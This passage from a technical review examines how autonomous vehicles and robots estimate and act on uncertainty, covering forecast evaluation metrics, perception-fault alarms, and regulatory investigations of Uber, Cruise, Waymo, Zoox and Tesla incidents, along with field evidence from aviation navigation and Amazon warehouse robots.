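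The main problem is that nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so HAICU never received the information whose value Shah and colleagues wanted to measure, and its lead must have another cause. They attribute the lead to better calibration, but the two learned predictors had the same expected calibration error at eight seconds (0.13), and HAICU's error was slightly higher at three seconds (0.19 against 0.17). HAICU may have learned better forecasts from its training data, which did include class probabilities, or benefited from sharing components between classes.

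HAICU's forecasts were also much narrower. The average entropies imply that Trajectron++'s typical region at eight seconds covered about 6.5 times the area, which would leave the planner little room. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of size by multiplying the covariances by a constant before the planner used them. The overall scores were:

| Covariance multiplied by | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
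|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Shrinking Trajectron++'s regions to a quarter of their area raised its score by only 0.02, so their size doesn't explain most of the gap. In one example, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a vehicle behind the car would turn right. The planner then kept clear of the wrong place, an error that resizing the regions can't correct.

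Scores tended to fall as the covariances grew, but the gains from shrinking them were within the margin of error. The largest covariances didn't make the car safer. HAICU's time to collision was 3.2 seconds with the original covariance and 2.0 seconds with the covariance multiplied by five, although this difference could be due to chance.

A real car probably shouldn't use the factor of one third that worked best in simulation. The simulator took the positions of other vehicles from the dataset, so the forecasts didn't have to account for a live tracker's errors. When da Silva Martins and colleagues tested pedestrian forecasts on real tracker output, the forecasts were often far too narrow.

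Standard prediction scores also did not match the driving results. HAICU had the largest position error of the three predictors at eight seconds, but the best driving score. Shah and colleagues conclude that the probability a forecast assigns to the true path predicts driving performance better than its position error does. But the constant-velocity predictor, which assigned the true path by far the lowest probability, still led to better driving than Trajectron++.

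### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

The standard scores give errors of the same size equal weight, even when they affect the car's plan differently. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, weight each error by how strongly the forecast affects the car's planning cost. They first learn a cost function that reproduces recorded driving. The slope of that cost with respect to a road user's forecast position, $g$, measures the forecast's influence on the plan.

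In their example, two forecasts of an approaching vehicle both have an average error of 0.075. One veers into the car's path and has a slope of 0.90, while the other veers away and has a slope of 0.21. The slope for the vehicle's true path is 0.57. The weight is

$$1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{forecast}}-g_{\text{true}}),$$

which gives 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The weighted errors are then 0.10 and 0.075.

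This weight penalizes only false alarms, such as the first forecast, which could cause an unnecessary swerve. The second forecast receives no penalty, although it understates the danger and a planner that trusts it may pass too close. Engineers who care more about misses than false alarms would need a different weight, which the method allows.

On recorded driving, Ivanovic and Pavone found that Trajectron++'s most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles that influenced the plan most. The nearest road users, such as pedestrians on a sidewalk, often had little influence on the plan, so distance is a poor measure of influence.

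### Regret

A slope describes small changes around one forecast. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, instead ask how much better the robot could have done if it had known what people would do. With $\hat a$ as the robot's actual actions, $h$ as what the people did and $R$ as the reward, the regret is

$$\max_a R(a,h)-R(\hat a,h).$$

Rewards from different situations are hard to compare. In one simulated scene, a car hit a stopped truck because it had predicted that the truck would move. In another, the car swerved aggressively around traffic. The regrets were almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities. They give each possible action a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the action's reward, and subtract the probability of the actual action from that of the best one. The collision then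 has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

Across 96 simulated driving scenes, only 7 of the 20 with the highest regret were also among the 20 with the largest prediction errors. In one scene with a large error, the predictor kept expecting a distant vehicle to change lanes, but this mistake made no difference to the car.

Regret can also help engineers choose training data. Retraining the predictor on the 20 highest-regret scenes out of 76 lowered the collision cost in new high-regret scenes from 10.8 to 3.8. Using 20 random scenes lowered it to 7.2, and using all 76 lowered it to 1.2. But the test contained only three new high-regret scenes, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

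Regret is less suitable for judging probabilities, because it evaluates a decision by its outcome. Suppose a predictor correctly gives a cyclist a 2% chance of turning, and the car reasonably drives on. If the cyclist turns, the regret is high even though the forecast was right. Engineers would need many similar cases to tell whether the 2% was wrong. They can also calculate regret only afterward, because the calculation depends on what everyone did.

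### Alarms that take the plan into account

Researchers often test whether runtime monitors recognize unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues calculated how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch a classifier's errors, using 54 combinations of image data and network. When the unfamiliar images showed unknown classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. Six real monitors also ranked differently depending on whether the test counted unfamiliar images or errors.

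Even a monitor that catches every error may stop a robot's mission too often, since many errors don't affect the plan. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) adds a second check after a monitor finds a fault. The software creates plausible corrected versions of the scene, such as one that includes a car the radar detected but the camera missed. It then predicts how dangerous the current plan would be in the perceived scene and in the corrected ones.

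Let $A$ and $B$ be the danger scores in the perceived and corrected scenes, and let $\theta$ be a high percentile of $A$, such as the 99th. The added risk is

$$\Pr(B>\theta\mid A\le\theta).$$

If a missed car is parked on a side street, $A$ and $B$ have nearly the same distribution and the added risk is small. If the car is about to cross the planned path, most values of $B$ exceed $\theta$. The software raises an alarm when a lower bound on the probability that $B$ exceeds $\theta$ is above 90%.

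The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated scenarios with perception faults, and 24 of those scenarios led to a collision. The alarm counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Collisions with an alarm | False alarms in 76 harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk, 99th percentile | 22 of 24 | 5 |
| Collision probability | 22 of 24 | 57 |
| Worst-case motion of all vehicles | 23 of 24 | 71 |

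On average, the first alarm came 4.7 seconds before the collision, which was usually early enough to brake. All three methods caught nearly every dangerous fault, so almost all of the benefit came from ignoring harmless ones.

However, Antonante and colleagues created the corrected scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene. A real monitor would have to work out the correction from faulty sensor data, and might suggest the wrong one or miss the fault. They also chose the percentile on the same scenarios they used for the results. Their mathematical bound gives no useful information at the 99th percentile with fewer than about 15,000 samples per scene, and they drew 1,000, so the test supports the score much more than its guarantee.

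### When better perception leads to worse decisions

A robot can also respond to uncertainty by spending more computation on a difficult image. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested whether this improves decisions. Their software runs a detector at low resolution and can run it again at a higher one. If $\pi(z)$ is the decision made from detections $z$, and $L$ is the loss given the true scene $s$, the value of the second run is

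$$V=L(\pi(z_{\text{low}}),s)-L(\pi(z_{\text{high}}),s).$$

A negative $V$ means the second run made the decision worse. In 850 recorded driving scenes, the higher resolution changed a simple braking controller's loss in about 8% of frames, and made it worse in 47% of those. For the other controllers and planners in the study's main results, the loss got worse in between 34% and 62% of the frames where it changed.

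Recovered objects and new false positives largely explain this pattern. In one set of braking tests, 76% of the frames where the higher resolution did harm had a new false object that the controller reacted to, while 62% of the frames where it helped had a recovered object that mattered. The effect also depended on the downstream module. Among 79 frames in which the second run affected both a braking controller and a learned planner, it helped one and harmed the other in 40.

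Running every frame of the 850 scenes at high resolution reduced the braking loss by 1%, with an interval from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. Perfect selection of at most one frame in five would have reduced it by 31%. Using detector uncertainty to choose which frames to rerun was no better than choosing at random in any of the main tests, though some learned selectors did better for braking.

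These results also come from evaluating one decision at a time. Cong and Luong checked 70 closed-loop simulations in which the change in perception affected the safety loss over the next eight seconds. The single-step value correctly predicted whether the change would help or harm in 57% of them, with an interval from 41% to 73%, so it may be no better than chance.

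## Accidents and recalls in which uncertainty was lost or mishandled

Cars on public roads have failed in many of the ways that the simulations predict, and official investigations sometimes show which step went wrong. The software may have had no warning signal, or it may have discarded or misread one. In other cases, a person gave a wrong answer or the fallback caused harm. The records usually describe the software's decisions but not its uncertainty, so they rarely establish whether a better uncertainty estimate would have prevented the accident.

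### Uber: a pedestrian whose history kept disappearing

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour.

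| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
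| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. A typical pedestrian walks about 6 meters in the 4.4 seconds the table covers, so her earlier positions would have shown her moving toward the car's lane, whatever the label. The changing labels were also a sign that the classifier was unreliable for this object, but the predictor used only the current label. The NTSB's timeline contains no class probabilities, so it doesn't show how confident the software was in each label.

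The correct label might not have been enough either, because Uber's software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's velocity, but only if it kept detecting them and labeling them as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it gave her no alert. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the previous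 six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The lost history mattered more than the delay. Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited the rate at which braking could build up to 5 meters per second cubed. Reaching the maximum braking of 7 meters per second squared therefore took up to 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have lowered the impact speed to between 30 and 35 miles per hour, or to a little over 20 miles per hour with the limit of 20 meters per second cubed that Uber adopted later. A car that started braking 88 meters away, about 4.5 seconds before the impact, could have stopped with gentle braking of 2.3 meters per second squared.

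The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her cell phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, which identified the pedestrian 88 meters away and braked in time. The simulation is evidence that the changes address this crash, but Uber already knew the scenario when it made them. Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour. It reported no increase in false alarms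 there, but this is little evidence of how often they would occur on faster roads.

### Cruise: moving after a misjudged impact

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi stopped, but its software classified the accident as a side impact, and the robotaxi began to pull over while she was pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her.

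General Motors, Cruise's owner, commissioned an analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her. It also failed to recognize that the car was already in the lane next to the curb, though according to CarExpert, that location error was not a leading cause.

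The software therefore misread the impact and chose a fallback suited to a different kind of accident. Leaving the traffic lane usually reduces the danger after a minor side impact, but any movement can be fatal when a person is under the car. Suppose driving with someone underneath is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the probability that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. After an impact involving a person, even a brief detection of legs should keep the probability above that limit. The published accounts don't show whether Cruise's software computed such a probability, or what confidence it assigned to a side impact.

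A remote assistant could hardly have intervened in time. At the reported speed of 7.7 miles per hour, the car would cover 20 feet in about 2 seconds, or about 4 seconds if it started from rest and braked to a stop.

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one reason was a failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. The company later cut 24% of its staff. It said it had updated the software, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed, so the update was never tested in driverless service.

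Zoox's software had a related weakness. The company recalled the software in May 2025 because a vehicle could lose track of a person next to it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, describes a separate system that detects impacts and notifies remote staff. The staff then examine the situation more closely. In a case like Cruise's, this system would help only if the vehicle stayed still until they had finished.

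### Waymo: a whole fleet asking at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily stopped the service in the area, told its cars to pull over and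 park, and brought them back to their depots in stages.

In this case, Waymo's cars requested help. The failure was in the response, which depended on people being available and left some cars blocking traffic while they waited. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment.

The assistants' total workload was probably modest. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, answering them all would have taken 58 hours of work. The roughly 70 assistants whom Waymo reported having on duty at a time two months later could have finished it in 50 minutes if the requests had been evenly spaced. But the 7,000 figure counts successful crossings, so it may omit cars that got stuck and requested help repeatedly. Waymo didn't disclose the number of requests, the waiting times, the number of stopped cars or the level of uncertainty that triggered a request.

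Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Waymo's account doesn't mention the networks, so their role is unclear. Extra staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection, and after an earthquake or a large fire, hundreds of such cars could block emergency vehicles.

Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing the street may then require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for assistants who handle each car separately.

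Waymo's remedy was to send all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This could prevent many requests for human confirmation. Suppose that 1 traffic light in 1,000 is normally dark, and that a car fails to see a working light 1 time in 1,000. When the car sees no light, there is only about a 50% chance that the light is really dark. In an area where the power company reports that 90% of the lights are out, the chance is 99.99%. A person no longer needs to confirm it, though the car still has to judge whether other drivers will yield. Wrong or outdated information would also reach every car at once. Waymo announced the update without test results, and only another large power cut would fully test it.

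### Waymo: the wrong answer about a school bus

Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 19 times between the start of the school year and December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). NHTSA began an evaluation in October, and on December 10 Waymo notified the regulator of a recall to update the software on 3,067 vehicles.

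On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed:

1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
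3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car stopped in time and asked the human assistant the right question, but then acted on the assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant was wrong or include the car's own estimate of whether the signals were active.

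The car could have treated the answer as evidence instead of as the truth. Suppose its software gave a 90% probability that the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.98}\approx 16\%.$$

That is far too high for driving past children, and the car was already in a safe place to wait. A second "No" from another assistant would lower the probability to about 0.4% if the two people's errors were independent, which they might not be, since both would see the same images. If the software had put the probability that the signals were active at only 10%, one "No" would have lowered it to 0.2%, and the car's decision would have been reasonable given what it knew.

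Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass school buses illegally after the recall. Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* reports that the school district saw new violations days after the software update. Another case occurred on January 14, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on March 25. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

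These incidents show that the updated software could still fail, but not whether it failed less often, because that would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update. It is also unclear how often the cars in the earlier incidents requested help. The NTSB opened its investigation in early 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 24 months, so its final report is unlikely before 2027.

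### Two recalls over unrecognized surroundings

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. But on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

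The recall filing describes no collisions, though The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one rider feared dying. The seven entries into construction zones on one day illustrate how errors can cluster across a fleet that runs the same software.

In its filing, Waymo attributed the events to the software failing to recognize the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The filing doesn't establish which fault caused each event, and it includes no confidence values. The two faults require different remedies, because better detection doesn't help if the planner gives a closed lane too little weight.

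The recall software is meant to address both faults. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which limits the possible harm while the detection is still uncertain. Waymo also introduced ways to identify planned construction zones and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that enters one. It began updating cars on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25 and had finished the updates by June 29. The filing includes no test results, which are needed because the May events followed earlier measures that Waymo had considered sufficient.

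Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis in July because their software might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the single event behind the recall. On June 20, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene. Smoke hid the scene, and firefighters had not yet closed it off with cones. The vehicle braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. A remote assistant guided it back out, and nobody was injured.

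The vehicle lacked a timely signal that smoke had reduced its view. It eventually braked, but late, and Zoox didn't identify in its filing what triggered the braking or how certain the software had been that the road was clear. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then released new software on July 15. The filing contains no test results.

A short period without another such event after the update would be weak evidence that the fix works. The recalled software had been in use for 58 days before the event. If such events happened on average once every 58 days, unchanged software would have a 37% chance of going another 58 days without one. Ruling out the old rate with 95% confidence would take about six months of similar driving without an event. Staged tests with artificial smoke would be faster, but they might not reproduce a real fire scene.

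Fire scenes are part of a wider problem. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the head of US vehicle safety had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers.

### Tesla: a monitor for poor visibility

NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can detect when its camera view has deteriorated. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates using only cameras as sensors, while the driver remains responsible for the car and serves as the fallback. Tesla added a runtime monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, when it began to phase out radar in 2021.

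NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine, including a fatal one in November 2023. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes reviewed, FSD had not detected common conditions such as glare, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. In some further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

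An alert at that point is nearly useless. At 65 miles per hour (29 meters per second), a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react travels 73 meters before braking. Braking at 7 meters per second squared takes another 60 meters, so the alert has to come at least 133 meters before the obstacle.

Tesla started developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. In a retrospective analysis, Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Even if that estimate is right, the other six would probably have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also believed that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to underreporting of crashes.

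On March 18, 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA (2026) estimated that it covers 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the figures that anyone would need to judge such a monitor:

- the confidence threshold that triggers each alert;
- the time between the first sign of poor visibility, its detection and the alert;
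- the numbers of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms.

In the letter, the regulator also asks about decisions that may have made warnings less effective. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The regulator asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers. It also asks about updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. If Tesla did this by raising a threshold, the monitor may now miss more real problems, but the regulator only asks whether there was such a trade-off.

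Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the questions, including those about alert thresholds and unnecessary braking. None of these documents gives the monitor's score before any of the crashes, so it is unclear whether the score stayed low, the threshold was too high, or the software failed to act on a high score in time.

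Stopping on a freeway can be deadly, even after a timely alarm. In *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (August 2026), Lambert reports that a Tesla was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. A similar death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier. The report doesn't establish why the car in Mesa had stopped, so the crash shows that a stationary car is dangerous on a freeway, but not that a fallback went wrong.

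The danger is greatest when visibility is poor, which a visibility monitor should detect. If fog limits a following driver's view to 60 meters, the driver cannot stop from 65 miles per hour before hitting a stationary car, because stopping takes 133 meters. But if the car ahead keeps moving at about 29 miles per hour, the driver can slow to that speed within the available distance. Until the car ahead can leave the road, slowing down may therefore be safer than stopping.

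## Field evidence that acting on uncertainty reduces failures

Researchers can't measure the benefit of acting on uncertainty from accident records alone, because they also have to estimate how many failures it prevented. Amazon has come closest to measuring this, by running competing methods side by side on its warehouse arms. Aircraft navigation has a much longer safety record but no comparison group. With underground robots, fighter jets and robotaxis, it is harder to tell whether uncertainty estimates helped prevent failures at all.

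### Error bounds for landing aircraft

Pilots can use satellite navigation to descend toward a runway through cloud, but a large undetected error could be fatal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore runs the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). Its reference stations, at precisely surveyed positions, measure the errors in the satellites' signals. WAAS then broadcasts corrections and estimates of how large the remaining errors may be.

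The aircraft's receiver turns these estimates into a bound on its own position error. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the error in the measured distance to satellite $i$, and $s_i$ the change in computed altitude for each meter of that error. The vertical bound is

$$\mathrm{VPL}=5.33\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}.$$

A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in 10 million cases. The international requirement is similarly strict, allowing the error to exceed a bound without a timely warning in at most about 2 approaches in 10 million.

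The receiver compares the bound with a fixed limit for each type of approach. According to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), an approach in which the pilot may descend to 200 feet before seeing the runway requires a vertical bound below 35 meters. A less demanding approach requires a vertical bound below 50 meters, and both require a horizontal bound below 40 meters. If the standard deviation of the altitude is 4 meters, the vertical bound is 21 meters and both approaches are available. If a solar storm disturbs the upper atmosphere and the standard deviation doubles, the bound rises to 43 meters, which rules out only the 200-foot approach. If the standard deviation reaches 10 meters, the bound is 53 meters and the pilot needs another way to land.

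Since WAAS opened to the public in August 2000, the FAA has found no case in which the error exceeded the bound and WAAS did not correct this within 6.2 seconds. In the last three months of 2025, the largest error at each of 41 monitoring sites was at most about a third of the bound at that moment.

The 25 years without a failure are meaningful evidence because the sites run continuously. An approach lasts about 150 seconds, so 41 sites cover 8.6 million approach-length periods a year. About 30 million independent periods without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 10 million per period, and the sites cover that many periods in three and a half years. The periods aren't fully independent, because one storm can affect many sites, but the record includes many storms.

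This reliability comes with reduced availability. Storms made some approaches unavailable somewhere in North America on most days of those three months. At Barrow, Alaska, the 200-foot approach was unavailable about 1% of the time.

The record shows that the bound is trustworthy, but it doesn't show how many accidents the bound has prevented, because there was no comparison group of aircraft that continued their approaches after the bound exceeded the limit. When the less demanding approach was available, the largest errors in those three months were below 14 meters, well within the limits. The FAA calculates its safety margins only for those times. Because the stations' true positions are known, the same data could also show how often the error was dangerous when the approach was barred.

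Engineers can compare satellite-based position estimates with the known positions of dozens of reference stations every second. Robots that rely on learned perception have no equivalent check, because nobody records the true position of every cyclist and power line they will pass.

### Warehouse arms that choose the likeliest pick

Amazon's Robin arms take packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and place them on small mobile robots. Each arm grips with up to eight suction cups, and a failed pick wastes time or drops a package. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts whether a pick will succeed from features such as the height of the package, the flatness of its surface and the number of cups that would touch it. Amazon trained the model on about 395,000 recorded picks.

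The software averages the predictions of five sets of decision trees for each candidate pick and ranks the candidates. The arm then carries out the highest-ranked pick it can reach without a collision. The fleet used the method for more than 200 million packages during the evaluation period, at up to 5 million a day.

Amazon ran a controlled comparison of six ranking methods by dividing a small share of the fleet's work among them, with about 1.16 million picks each. "Least covered first" means the arm gives priority to packages with nothing on top of them.

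| How the arm chose a package | Where it gripped | Failed picks |
|---|---|---|
| Least covered first, then highest | Near the center | 7.7% |
| Highest first | Near the center | 7.8% |
| Least covered first, then predicted success | Near the center | 7.2% |
| Predicted success only | Near the center | 6.3% |
| Least covered first, then highest | Anywhere | 9.4% |
| Predicted success only | Anywhere | 6.9% |

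Ranking by predicted success alone cut failures by 19% compared with the first method. The groups worked at the same time in the same fleet, so a change in packages or equipment is unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing different periods would have been much less reliable. The fleet's overall failure rate with a learned ranking was 2%, lower than in any of the six groups, so conditions must have differed considerably. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) warns that before-and-after comparisons are prone to bias and can't reliably identify the better method when the differences are small.

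This is strong evidence that predicting success prevents failures, but it isn't evidence that the predictions are calibrated, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Amazon also included extra failures in the training data, so that they made up 15% of the examples, compared with about 6% of ordinary picks. Unless the engineers corrected for this, a pick with a true success probability of 95% would get a score of about 86%. The ranking would stay the same, but a rule such as "ask a person below 90%" would trigger far too often. Part of the gain also comes from using information that the older methods ignored, such as surface flatness.

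*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) improved on the learned ranking by shifting and rotating each candidate pick to raise its predicted success. Searching for high scores can exploit a model's mistakes, but missed picks still fell from 2.23% to 1.80% in 2 million picks on test equipment. The share of picks that lifted several packages at once rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. The model had learned to predict only missed picks, so its score did not penalize lifting several packages.

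### A robot that needs the probability itself

Another Amazon robot packs items into fabric shelves, and its software uses the predicted probability in a calculation instead of only a ranking. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, choose the item, the shelf compartment and the movement that give the highest expected packing rate. If the robot has packed $N$ items in time $T$, an attempt with success probability $p$ has an expected rate of

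$$p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_s}+(1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_f},$$

where $t_s$ and $t_f$ are the predicted times for a success and a failure. An overconfident $p$ would make the robot waste time on attempts that are likely to fail, so the team calibrated the model.

They then compared it with a simpler method that ranked each type of movement by its average success rate. The software randomly assigned each arriving shelf unit to one of the two methods. The robot packed 326 items an hour with the learned probabilities and 308 with the simpler method, a gain of 6%. Both methods used the same robot and some estimate of risk, so this test comes closer than the package test to isolating the value of a probability for each case. But it was much smaller, covering 922 shelf units at one workstation, and it measured speed, not dropped or damaged items.

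The same robot also shows what can happen when software detects a problem and continues anyway. Elastic bands hold items in the shelves, and a second device pulls the bands aside. In 4.8% of 100,000 attempts, this device failed to clear them completely. The robot continues even when it detects this, because 60% of such attempts still succeed. But these attempts caused 19% of the cases where an item fell to the floor. So an item fell in about 15% of attempts with a band in the way, compared with 3% of the others.

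If the robot detected every such case and stopped, it would avoid about 700 falls and delay about 2,900 successful placements. Stopping is worthwhile if a fall is worse than four delayed placements, which seems likely when a person has to retrieve the item. Hudson and colleagues say the behavior needs to change as the system grows, and they are developing a model to decide when to abort.

### Underground robots

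The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, sent teams of robots through unfamiliar tunnels and caves. Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, describe the navigation software of a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The software estimates the danger of each patch of ground from features such as slopes, steps and drops, and it increases the uncertainty where sensor data are sparse. If a patch's estimated danger has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the planner uses the conditional value at risk, which for a normal distribution is

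$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The worst fraction is $1-\alpha$ here, so a higher $\alpha$ means more caution.

Suppose one patch has an estimated danger of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At $\alpha$ = 0.1, their values are 0.31 and 0.24, so the robot prefers the second patch. At $\alpha$ = 0.9, they are 0.39 and 0.55, so it prefers the first. If the robot is trapped, the software gradually lowers $\alpha$ until it finds a way out, which is one way to address the freezing robot problem.

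The team measured the effect of $\alpha$ only in simulation. On 50 random maps, cautious settings produced longer but less risky paths. The simulation assigned random danger values to the ground and assumed that the robot always knew its position. The results therefore show that the planner makes the intended trade-off, but not that a real robot would fall less often.

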